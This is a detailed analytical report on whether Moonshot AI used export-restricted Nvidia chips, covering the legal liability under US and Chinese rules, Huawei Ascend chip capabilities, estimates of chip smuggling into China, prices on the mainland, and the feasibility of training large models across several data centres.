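| Moonshot bought Blackwells and shipped them to China | Moonshot | Smuggling if it evaded tax or a restriction; otherwise no known published ban | Illegal without a licence |
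| Moonshot bought Blackwells from a dealer in China | The dealer or an earlier owner | Moonshot liable if it knowingly bought directly from a smuggler | Illegal export; Moonshot liable if it knew |
| Moonshot bought Blackwells and kept them in Thailand | Nobody | No import | Illegal without a licence |
| Moonshot rented Blackwells from a Chinese owner on the mainland | The owner or a dealer | Importer responsible; Moonshot liable only if it conspired or otherwise took part | Illegal export; Moonshot liable if it knew |
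| Moonshot rented Blackwells in Thailand | Nobody | No import; data and technology rules may apply | Generally legal if the data centre got the chips legally; large rentals now need a licence |
| Moonshot used Alibaba's H20s or H800s on the mainland | Alibaba or a supplier | Legal if declared and taxed; later purchases may have defied guidance | Legal if exported before controls took effect |
| Moonshot used Alibaba's H200s on the mainland | Alibaba or a supplier | Depends on the import date and declaration | Almost certainly an illegal export |
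| Moonshot used Alibaba's chips abroad | Nobody | No import; data and technology rules may apply | Depends on who owned the chips and how they got them |

The evidence partly supports the headline's claim about US export controls. If the two Chinese firms had Blackwells in their mainland data centres, somebody almost certainly broke US rules to get them there, since the US government did not license such sales. Moonshot would share the liability if it knew. Any engineers who connected Blackwell servers in China must have known what the machines were, and the US ban was well known. But the evidence that the servers were in China is weak, and US law then allowed companies to get around the controls by renting chips in Thailand.

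The claim that Moonshot broke Chinese import controls lacks support. Supporting it would require either a customs record showing a false declaration or unpaid tax, or an official order against Blackwells that was in force when the servers arrived, as well as evidence that Moonshot took part. Tom's Hardware offered none of these. Its reporting does support the claim that Moonshot used Nvidia chips while Beijing was pressing Chinese companies to buy domestic ones, which put the company at odds with the government's industrial policy.

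## Why Beijing favours Chinese chips and why developers still train on Nvidia

Beijing wants Chinese AI companies to use Chinese chips. Many now do for inference, but moving training to them has been harder. In September 2026, leading labs such as DeepSeek still trained largely on Nvidia chips and then used more domestic chips to run the finished models, according to *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times. Moonshot has reportedly relied on Nvidia for both training and inference.

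### Beijing's reasons

Officials gave their most formal reason, security, when the CAC summoned Nvidia in 2025 over possible backdoors in the H20. Anyone who could track a chip or switch it off from abroad would have power over whatever ran on it, a worry that applies to any American chip. Beijing wants to reserve inference for Chinese processors, possibly to protect data, since models handle customers' conversations and documents during inference. This also suits Chinese chipmakers, whose products do best at inference.

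Chinese companies that depend on Nvidia can also lose their supply whenever US policy changes, as happened with the H20 in 2025. *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Liu Qingfeng, chair of the AI company iFlytek, described the alternative as "independence and controllability" in October, when he presented a model built on domestic chips.

Beijing also wants Huawei, Cambricon and smaller chipmakers to have customers they might not win in open competition. Bloomberg describes Huawei as leading both the drive for self-sufficiency and a Beijing-backed campaign to sell Chinese technology abroad. Huawei has been exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, where its chips would be hard to sell if China's own AI companies avoided them.

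The government has had to balance these aims against its developers' immediate needs. Analysts quoted by Feng saw the July decision to admit some H200s as a way to "temporarily ease" the shortage of chips for frontier training while domestic makers caught up. Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai export-control lawyer, thought Chinese chips were unlikely to fill the gap in the near term.

### How assured orders are meant to help

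A chipmaker pays for design and tooling before it sells anything, so each extra order spreads those costs over more chips. Higher volume also helps engineers find the causes of defects, so more of the chips on each silicon wafer work and each working chip costs less.

Software improves with use too. Developers program Nvidia's chips through its CUDA software, and Huawei released its own counterpart, CANN, in 2018. The research group Epoch AI attributes much of Nvidia's software advantage to frontier developers, who use the chips intensively and discover what slows them down. Nvidia can then fix the problem in software or in its next chip. Epoch AI thinks Chinese labs could do the same for Huawei, because they have little compute to waste and export controls are leading them to do more of their work on Huawei's Ascend chips.

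There are signs of this. Huawei acknowledged in a September 2025 keynote, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, that customers had raised many issues with Ascend after DeepSeek published its models. Chi and Xu (2026) report in the state-run Global Times article *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* that on 1 December 2026 DeepSeek released the code of DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve models on Ascend chips. But Epoch AI considers CANN years behind CUDA and finds that Chinese labs still choose Nvidia when they can get it.

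Any effect on cost is harder to see. Huawei recently raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60 percent, citing tight component supply, according to The Straits Times. When a chipmaker has already sold everything it can make, another customer only lengthens the queue. Import restrictions may still help smaller chipmakers, and a protected market makes investing in new capacity safer for all of them. For now, though, Huawei is probably gaining more in software experience than in lower manufacturing costs.

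### The best Chinese chips of 2026

Huawei's main chips in 2026 are the older Ascend 910C and two versions of the Ascend 950. The 950PR has slower, more readily available memory and is meant for the first stage of inference, when a model processes the prompt. The 950DT has faster memory, which helps more when the model generates its answer. The table gives theoretical maximums, based on Epoch AI's figures and the makers' specifications. Computing power is in trillions of operations per second.

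| Chip | Computing power, 8-bit | Computing power, 4-bit | Memory | Memory speed | Link speed per chip, each way | Chips in one fast-linked group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | No 8-bit floating point; about 780 at 16 bits | Not supported | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 0.4 TB/s | 384 |
| Ascend 950PR | 1,000 | 2,000 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 1.0 TB/s | Up to 8,192 |
| Ascend 950DT | 1,000 | 2,000 | Up to 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 1.0 TB/s | Up to 8,192 |
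| Nvidia H200 | About 1,980 | Not supported | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 0.45 TB/s | 8 |
| Nvidia B300 | About 4,500 | 13,500 | 288 GB | 8.0 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | 8, or 72 in a GB300 rack |

The 950DT comes close to the H200 in memory but is only half as fast at arithmetic. The B300 is 4.5 times as fast as the 950DT at 8-bit arithmetic and almost seven times as fast at 4-bit. Chinese chips compare much better with the H20. Even the 910C calculates about five times as fast, though it reads its memory more slowly. Beijing could therefore discourage H20 purchases without depriving developers of a good training chip.

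The 950 improves on the 910C in some respects, but it scores lower on total processing performance, the measure used in the US export rules, at about 8,000 compared with about 12,500. Huawei shrank the two pieces of silicon that do the calculating from about 665 square millimetres each to about 400. Epoch AI thinks it did so because smaller pieces are easier to manufacture without defects.

The gap is narrower when price is taken into account. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips offer equal memory speed per dollar. A developer that mostly needs memory speed, as many do for inference, would lose little by buying the 950DT. Chinese companies can't legally buy a B300 at the US price anyway.

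Huawei plans to release the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, with 288 gigabytes of memory and a memory speed of 9.6 terabytes a second, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). Its memory would be faster than that of Nvidia's B300. Huawei brought the training version of the 960 forward by three quarters, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026). But Nvidia is also improving its chips, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

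### Output, market share and waiting times

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Half of them will be 950PRs, 430,000 will be 910Cs and 320,000 will be 950DTs. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in the same year, most of them far more powerful than Huawei's. Huawei's output will have the processing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, compared with about 23 million for Nvidia's.

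Nvidia can't sell most of those chips in China. Huawei's Eric Xu says Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's there, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), although the company conceded that data on Nvidia's share are hard to collect. The claim is plausible, since Beijing had kept out most new Nvidia chips for a year. Chi and Xu reported that about 2 million data-centre AI chips were shipped in the first half of 2026 and that the domestic share was rising, but gave no percentage. If Huawei delivered half of its estimated annual output in those six months, it had a little over a third of the market.

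In July a researcher at a major Chinese technology company told The Information that domestic chips were backordered by several months, according to Tom's Hardware. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that by September Huawei had shelved its plan to sell AI chips worldwide because demand in China exceeded supply. Huawei did schedule a cloud service using Ascend 950s for foreign customers from 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026).

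One large customer can take much of the supply. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, half of the supply Epoch AI estimates for the whole of 2026. Other developers run short of chips. According to Chi and Xu, Yan Junjie, founder of the AI company MiniMax, gave his new model, M4, a score of 50 out of 100 in December and blamed limited computing power.

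### Limits on manufacturing and memory

Huawei relies increasingly on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. US export controls keep SMIC from buying the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Epoch AI reports that SMIC's best mass-production process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process for Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell. Huawei can compensate by using larger pieces of silicon or combining more of them in each chip, but both raise the risk that a defect ruins the product.

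Memory is the tighter limit for now. Fast AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies placed beside the processor. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before US controls took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026.

Chinese production is only beginning to replace foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, and the smaller XMC can supply enough HBM for 240,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips this year, and that smuggled memory will be enough for another 80,000. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei can't count on getting all of that memory, because Cambricon, Baidu, Alibaba and other chip designers want it too.

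Even the estimate for 2026 may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume by 25 November, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source. Until Huawei discloses who makes this memory, outsiders can't tell how much its newest chips still depend on foreign parts.

### Why inference is easier to move

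If a server fails during inference, the operator can send its requests to another copy of the model, and a slow chip delays only a few customers. In training, one slow chip holds up all the others, and if a chip fails, engineers may have to restart the whole job from the last saved copy. So a chip that is reliable enough for inference can be a poor choice for a training run that lasts months.

Training also depends more on the connections between chips. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 chips, any of which can communicate with the others at full speed. The new SuperPoD has 8,192, but Huawei had to arrange them in layers, with 64 in a rack and 16 racks in a pod. Each 950 can send data into that network at the 1 terabyte a second shown in the table, but the data may reach a distant chip more slowly. Epoch AI points out that Huawei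 hasn't published the measurements needed to check.

Numerical formats are another reason developers train on Nvidia. Chips calculate faster with shorter numbers, but the rounding errors are larger. Inference tolerates these errors fairly well, which is why Moonshot could publish K3 in a four-bit format. In training, small errors can build up over many thousands of steps until the model stops improving. Nvidia has offered 8-bit floating-point arithmetic since the Hopper generation, so developers have had years to learn where they can use it safely. Huawei's 910C lacks the format. The 950 has it, but developers must test their methods again on the new chip.

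Software is another obstacle to training on Chinese chips. Training a model requires calculating how each parameter contributed to an error and then adjusting all the parameters, which involves many operations that inference doesn't need. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. DeepSeek then went back to Nvidia.

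Inference on Ascend has its own problems. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes the Ascend version of vLLM, a popular program for serving models, as a separate codebase that only partly matches the features available on Nvidia chips and varies between versions. Still, a developer can solve such problems one model at a time. With DeepInfer, DeepSeek reported a median wait of 277 milliseconds before the first word of an answer, for prompts averaging 98,000 tokens, and output of 138 tokens a second. A wait that short probably depends on reusing work from earlier requests, but the figures come from a live commercial service.

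### Large models trained on Chinese chips

The researcher who described the delivery delays also told The Information that training a frontier model on Chinese chips was difficult or impossible, and that the chips were a generation or two behind Nvidia's. This account comes from one unnamed person who may have wanted easier access to Nvidia hardware, but the gap it describes is consistent with Epoch AI's figures. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) also reported in June that Chinese chipmakers were doing well in inference but struggling with training.

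By late 2026, though, several developers had trained large models on domestic chips.

| Model | Developer | Parameters, total and active | Domestic hardware | Work done on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-2.0 (June) | Meituan | 1.6 trillion; 48 billion | About 50,000 chips, maker not named | All training |
| DeepSeek V4 | Post-trained by a Huawei-led team (June) | 1.6 trillion total | About 1,000 Ascend 910Cs | Post-training only |
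| Spark-X2.6 (October) | iFlytek | 293 billion; 30 billion | "Fully domestic" computing; number for training not given | Training, according to the company |
| Xing4.1-Preview (December) | China Telecom | 285 billion; 17 billion | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs | All training |
| Seed-OSS series | ByteDance | Not given | Domestic chips, number not given | Pretraining |

The DeepSeek case is the weakest evidence. DeepSeek used domestic chips only for inference with V4-Pro, according to Shen (2026), in *Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips*. A Huawei-led team then gave the finished model further training, according to a Shenzhen government statement reported by James (2026) in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. A related experiment in *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) ran for 800 steps on 128 chips without a failed step, but it covered at most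 840 million tokens, while Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 on more than 35 trillion.

China Telecom's engineers published much more detail in *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), which describes the 910C as strong in matrix multiplication, the main operation in a language model, but weaker in other calculations and in memory speed. They therefore chose 45 wide layers over 60 narrower ones, because each layer adds steps that the 910C handles badly. This raised training speed by about 10 percent. They also rewrote how the system divides work among chips. All this took time that a developer with Nvidia chips could have spent on the model itself.

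LongCat-2.0 is the best evidence against the researcher's view. Meituan did not name its chip supplier, but it used Huawei's library for communication between chips, which suggests that it trained the model on Huawei's Ascend chips. *LongCat-2.0*, the notes Meituan published with the model, reports that pretraining never had to go back to an earlier saved copy. The model scored 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, compared with 58.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 69.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Meituan tested its own model and took the other two scores from their developers' reports. On these results, LongCat-2.0 was near the frontier but not at it. K3 came out two weeks after LongCat-2.0, with a clear lead over every other open model.

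Meituan needed a lot of hardware to succeed. By the rule of thumb used earlier for K3, pretraining LongCat-2.0 took about 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly half the estimate for K3. Meituan reports that this took "millions of accelerator-days". If that means at least two million, each chip averaged less than 60 trillion useful operations a second, about a sixth of the rate assumed earlier for an H200. The estimate is rough, since Meituan's total may include work that the rule of thumb leaves out. But it suggests that the researcher was right to call training on Chinese chips "difficult", though not "impossible".

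### Where K3 fits

Huawei and Alibaba Cloud both supported K3 from the day Moonshot released its weights, according to DIGITIMES's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 secures Day 0 support* (2026). This support means engineers have adapted the software so that customers can run the model. It is not evidence that Moonshot serves its own users on Huawei's Ascend chips, and the only reports on which chips it uses for that mention Nvidia H20s.

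On paper, the Ascend 950 is better suited to K3 than Nvidia's H20. It does more than three times as much 8-bit arithmetic and can calculate directly in 4-bit formats, which the H20 can't. A SuperPoD rack also holds 64 linked chips, the smallest group that Moonshot recommends for K3. If Moonshot does use H20s, it may be because they were available, while the 950DT was not due in volume until late 2026.

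Moonshot would have lost far more by using Chinese chips for training. Under the earlier assumptions, about 3,000 Blackwells could pretrain K3 in three months. At the rate estimated for LongCat-2.0, the same job would take about 42,000 Chinese chips, or half as many if Meituan counted the two processors inside each 910C separately. Moonshot would have needed a cluster nearly as large as Meituan's, at a time when Huawei's customers were waiting months for delivery.

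## The number, price and usefulness of unapproved chips in China

Hundreds of thousands of restricted Nvidia chips have probably reached mainland China, but buyers pay several times the US price for them and often can't get enough in one place to train a large model. Most public estimates count chips exported in breach of US rules. Importing them did not necessarily break a Chinese rule, and Epoch AI notes that selling such chips inside China is not illegal.

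### Epoch AI's estimate

The most fully explained estimate is in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). It concludes that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in chips with the combined processing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's AI computing power, and the upper end would be more than half.

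Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI estimated the total from both ends of the trade. On the export side, it collected allegations from indictments and news investigations about chips that left legitimate supply chains in 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts known to have failed. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes a Florida case in which prosecutors said a fake property company got 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, to China. Epoch AI counts those as 126 H100-equivalents and excludes the shipments in the same case that law enforcement stopped.

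The allegations add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowered this figure to account for claims that may be false and chips that may never have reached China. It then raised the figure to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that journalists and investigators had detected about a quarter of the total. This gave a central estimate of 530,000.

On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, most selling between 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gave 700,000 chips. Epoch AI ran both calculations many times with different random values for the uncertain quantities, then combined the results, giving more weight to the export side.

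The two estimates are fairly close but not fully independent, because some deals appear in both. The detection rate is also a guess, based partly on how often authorities catch tax evasion and corporate fraud. Lowering it from 80 to 10 percent would make the export-side estimate eight times as large.

Two cases account for nearly nine tenths of the allegedly smuggled chips. One (141,000 H100-equivalents) involves Super Micro servers, and the company's co-founder has pleaded not guilty. The other (111,000) involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that denies smuggling.

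The Megaspeed case has become less certain since Epoch AI published its estimate in April. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that an Nvidia audit failed to find about 50,000 of the 136,000 chips Megaspeed had imported, but that Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of them. Leaving Megaspeed out would cut the alleged total to about 171,000 H100-equivalents. But Grunewald also cites a report in The Information, based on two sources, that one broker had helped move about 240,000 banned chips into China. These may include chips that Megaspeed bought.

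Epoch AI's estimate covers only hardware that physically entered China, so it excludes any GB300s Moonshot may have used in Thailand. Grunewald thinks smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of the computing power available to Chinese AI companies.

### Other estimates of the volume

CNAS, a Washington think tank, made an earlier estimate. Its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) reports that six news outlets had independently found evidence of large-scale smuggling. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, later extended the CNAS figures to 2025. The table gives 90 percent intervals in brackets, as Epoch AI reports them. The figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis are converted from electrical power, as explained below.

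| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 only | 140,000 (20,000 to 800,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| SemiAnalysis | Published November 2026, period not stated | Roughly 860,000 to 1.2 million | Roughly 1.2 to 1.9 million |

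The CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed the CNAS assumptions about dealers. Epoch AI's total is higher than ChinaTalk's mainly because it assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each of which counts as more than two H100s.

SemiAnalysis instead compares the number of AI chips Nvidia's suppliers make with the number it can find in data centres. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, wrote that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, not counting the models Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converted this to as many as 1.5 million chips, allowing one kilowatt per chip. An eight-chip server draws about 10 kilowatts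 with H200s and 14 with B300s, so 1.5 gigawatts would more plausibly run 1.2 million H200s or 860,000 B300s. The number of chips would be lower if the 1.5 gigawatts includes power for cooling.

These figures look much higher than Epoch AI's, but they may also cover most of 2026. If smuggling continued at the rate Epoch AI estimated for 2025, Epoch AI's total would have reached about 1.1 million H100-equivalents by mid-November, close to the bottom of the SemiAnalysis range. Most of the data behind the SemiAnalysis figures are private, so outsiders can't check them the way they can check Epoch AI's.

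SemiAnalysis published some supporting trade statistics in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does, but much of that gap arises because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it was first sent. The prices of servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia are better evidence, because they averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines. Nanos and colleagues estimate the trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 each, that would be 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips if every server held eight.

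Juniewicz's narrower comparison, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, supports the same conclusion. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Both comparisons depend on Chinese import records, so somebody must have declared these servers to Chinese customs at high values. If many of them contained restricted chips, the deception was mostly on the export side. That would fit the lawyers' view in 2025 that an importer who paid the border taxes was safe in China. The records don't show whether importers described the chips accurately.

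Researchers have also looked for the chips through their buyers. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced some to Chinese universities.

Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket". That is fair relative to Nvidia's sales, since Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power. But they matter far more in China, where the legal supply is small.

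The number of unapproved chips in China also makes the claims about Moonshot easier to believe. Epoch AI's figures imply that about 140,000 Blackwells entered the country in 2025. The roughly 3,000 needed to pretrain K3 in three months would be about 2 percent of them, though this doesn't show that Moonshot used any.

### Prices inside China

By the end of October 2026, an eight-chip H200 server had tripled in price to more than 6 million yuan, and sellers in mainland China were asking more than 20 million yuan (about $3 million) for a Blackwell server. Both prices come from one unnamed person in the Reuters story carried by AsiaOne.

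Later reports support the Blackwell price. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) gave a price of $2.8 million for B300 hardware on 9 November. By 26 November the price had reached as much as $3.4 million, according to *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026). This was five or six times the US price, which implies a US price of $570,000 to $680,000 per server. *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* (Hindustan Times, 2026) gives the same upper figure, but it and Ferreira's article probably draw on one investigation by the South China Morning Post.

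In mid-2025 an eight-chip B200 server cost 3 million yuan or more in China. The B300 is a better chip with more memory, so the two prices aren't strictly comparable, but the difference between the chips can't explain a nearly sevenfold price increase.

These are asking prices, and some sellers may have had nothing to deliver. *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) cites resellers in Shenzhen who said that B300 servers were already out of stock and that customers were having to settle for H200s, H100s or even A100s. An asking price of $3 million for an out-of-stock server shows that buyers are desperate, but they may not actually be paying that much.

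Smugglers have a strong incentive to keep trying. On these figures, a dealer who gets one B300 server into China has more than $2 million to share with intermediaries and to cover the risk of losing the server. Greg Thomas, whose firm monitors unofficial chip sales, told Gerut that export controls had made advanced chips scarce enough to be almost irresistible to smugglers.

### The Qingyang rent

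Under the disputed lease in Qingyang, Moonshot, which denies any relationship with the servers' owner, was to pay 432 million yuan for 32 servers, or 13.5 million yuan (about $2 million) each. That contract price is about two thirds of the October asking price for a Blackwell server. The owner borrowed 6.25 million yuan per server from a bank. It may also have used its own money, but the loan suggests that it paid much less for the servers in the summer than sellers were asking in October.

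Whether the rent was high depends on how long the lease lasted, which Stan does not report. The table works out the rate for several possible lease lengths and compares each with the US rate in October, which 方 gives as $7.72 an hour for each B300.

| Length of lease | Rent per chip per hour | Compared with the US rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $28.90 | 3.7 times |
| 2 years | $14.45 | 1.9 times |
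| 3 years | $9.63 | 1.2 times |
| 5 years | $5.78 | 0.75 times |

Bloomberg calculated that the rent was roughly 350 percent above the US rate, or about four and a half times as much. If the US rate was $7.72 an hour, the lease would be for about ten months. Bloomberg may have used a lower rate, since the deal dates from August and customers who commit for longer usually pay less per hour. A US rate of about $6.40 would imply a one-year lease, and a rate of about $3.20 a two-year lease. A lease of about a year therefore seems most likely, though this is only an inference from Bloomberg's percentage.

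A year's rent in Qingyang was two thirds of the server's purchase price, and US rents were also high relative to purchase prices. At $7.72 per chip per hour, an eight-chip server rented out all year in the US would bring in about $540,000, most of what it cost to buy. The Qingyang owner would have earned far more in dollars, but no larger a share of the server's price. Part of the rent may also have paid for electricity, networking and staff.

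### What the premiums reveal

A price gap between China and the United States shows that Chinese buyers want more chips than they can get at the US price. It doesn't show how many chips reach China, because prices rise when demand grows as well as when supply shrinks.

The H200's price tripled in the same year that Washington began to license it, which suggests that Beijing's restrictions caused the rise. The US rule could permit exports of up to a million chips, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), and that much legal supply should have lowered the price. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered the mainland under US licences by November, while about 600,000 were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. Most likely, Beijing would not let more in.

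But US policy also contributed to the premium. If an H200 server cost 2 million yuan before tax, the 25 percent US tariff and China's 13 percent value-added tax would raise the price to about 2.8 million. More importantly, the Shenzhen resellers reported that people buy the H200 when they can't get a Blackwell, so the US ban on Blackwells increases demand for the H200 and raises its price. Beijing could lower that price by admitting the chips in Hong Kong.

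The Blackwell premium depends much more directly on the US ban, since no known Chinese rule names these chips. But the premium might last even if the US lifted the ban, because Beijing could limit Blackwell imports as it has limited imports of the H200.

For the B300, a worldwide shortage mostly doesn't explain these prices. US rents fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19 in late November, while Chinese rents rose by nearly 10 percent from mid-November, according to 方. A worldwide shortage would have raised rents in both countries. Data centres elsewhere in Asia were looking for American customers to rent their capacity (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*), and a day later thousands of B300s were reportedly up for sale (Stan, 2026, *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*).

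The split between the markets fits the US remote-access rule of 19 November. Asian data centres lost Chinese customers, who then had to look for chips on the mainland. But the pressure had started earlier. Downing reported on 9 November that Nvidia wanted its cloud partners to reserve at least 51 percent of their capacity for customers outside China.

More expensive memory could have raised the price of the H200, since Huawei blamed tight component supply for its own recent price rise. But if memory made up half the cost of a 2-million-yuan server, memory prices would have to rise fivefold to bring the server to 6 million, and such a rise would also increase server prices in other countries. Memory probably accounts for only part of the increase, though it is harder to rule out as the full explanation than it is for the B300, because the Reuters source gave no foreign price for the H200.

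Chinese buyers also pay extra to get more computing power in fewer machines. For 20 million yuan they could buy three H200 servers, with about a third more total 16-bit computing power than one B300 server, and more memory. Some still want the Blackwell B300, partly because it supports 4-bit arithmetic, which makes running a finished model faster, and partly because fewer, faster chips are easier to connect.

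### Scattered servers and single clusters

Estimates of the total volume overstate how useful these chips are for training, because many are in small groups. According to news reports cited by Epoch AI, one Chinese seller said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000. Under the assumptions used for the Alibaba cluster, pretraining K3 on 300 H200s would take nearly six years. A developer would have to combine many such purchases. Moonshot's engineers reportedly faced this problem when they connected eight-chip Blackwell servers across data centres.

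The simplest way to train at two sites is to put a copy of the model at each. Each site works through different text and calculates how it would adjust every parameter. The sites then exchange their results and average them, so both begin the next step with the same model. K3 uses only a few of its experts for each piece of text, but a large batch will use nearly all of them, so the sites have to exchange values for all 2.8 trillion parameters.

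At two bytes per parameter, that is 5.6 terabytes in each direction. A 400-gigabit link carries 50 gigabytes a second, so the transfer would take about 112 seconds. If K3 processed 60 million tokens in each step, training on 30 trillion tokens in three months would take 500,000 steps of about 16 seconds each. If the chips waited 112 seconds after every step, they would be idle nearly 90 percent of the time.

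Engineers can shorten the wait by sharding, or dividing the parameters among many servers. If 100 servers at each site each handle a hundredth of the model, and each has its own 400-gigabit link to the other site, the exchange takes just over one second. The total amount of data is the same, so the exchange still takes 112 seconds if all 100 servers share a single link. Fast connections for every server are routine inside a data centre, but the operator has to build or rent that capacity between cities.

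The alternative is to exchange results less often. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on eight groups of chips that worked separately for hundreds of steps before combining their results. The model was about as good as one trained in the usual way, with 500 times less communication. For K3, a 112-second exchange after every 500 steps would add about 1.4 percent to the training time.

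*Streaming DiLoCo* (Douillard et al., 2025) improved the method. Sites exchanged one part of the model at a time, kept training while the data travelled, and sent each value with fewer bits, which cut the bandwidth needed about a hundredfold. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a related approach to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines spread across three continents. K3 has 280 times as many parameters. Copies of a model also diverge more the longer they are trained separately, so a developer would have to test how rarely sites could synchronise a model like K3 without making it worse.

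None of these methods makes very small sites useful for training a whole copy of K3. Training can take up to 16 bytes of memory per parameter, including stored adjustments, or about 45 terabytes for the whole model. A server with eight B300s has 2.3 terabytes of memory, so a site would need about 20 servers to hold one copy. The 32 servers said to be in Qingyang would be enough, but a trader's four or five would not. Developers can instead split one copy between sites, but then each site has to wait for results from the others in the middle of every step.

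Nvidia told Gerut that it provides no service or support for diverted systems, which is another disadvantage of using unapproved servers in a long training run. An operator that can't get a faulty part replaced may have to keep spare servers, at 20 million yuan each.

It is unknown how Moonshot connected its data centres. The press accounts don't give the number of sites, the distance between them or the speed of the links. Moonshot may also have avoided most of the problem by giving the sites different jobs. In post-training, a model writes large numbers of practice answers, which separate sites can produce without constant contact. The sites need only an updated copy of the model from time to time. In K3's four-bit format, that copy is about 1.4 terabytes and would take about 28 seconds to send over the same 400-gigabit link.

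## What Chinese authorities did about unapproved chips, and why

Chinese customs has inspected shipments of Nvidia chips and refused entry to some, but nobody has reported a seizure, fine or prosecution over Nvidia AI chips on the mainland. The only publicly known Chinese investigation of Moonshot concerns user data. Commentators and analysts have offered several explanations for this apparent leniency. The one that best fits the known facts is that officials care mainly about purchases large enough to take business from Chinese chipmakers, though this explains the handling of the H200 better than the handling of Blackwell.

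### The port inspections of autumn 2025

Three people told the Financial Times in October 2025 that customs had sent teams to major ports across China to check semiconductor shipments. The teams worked with the CAC and were originally meant to make sure companies followed its recent, unpublished guidance to stop ordering the chips Nvidia makes for China.

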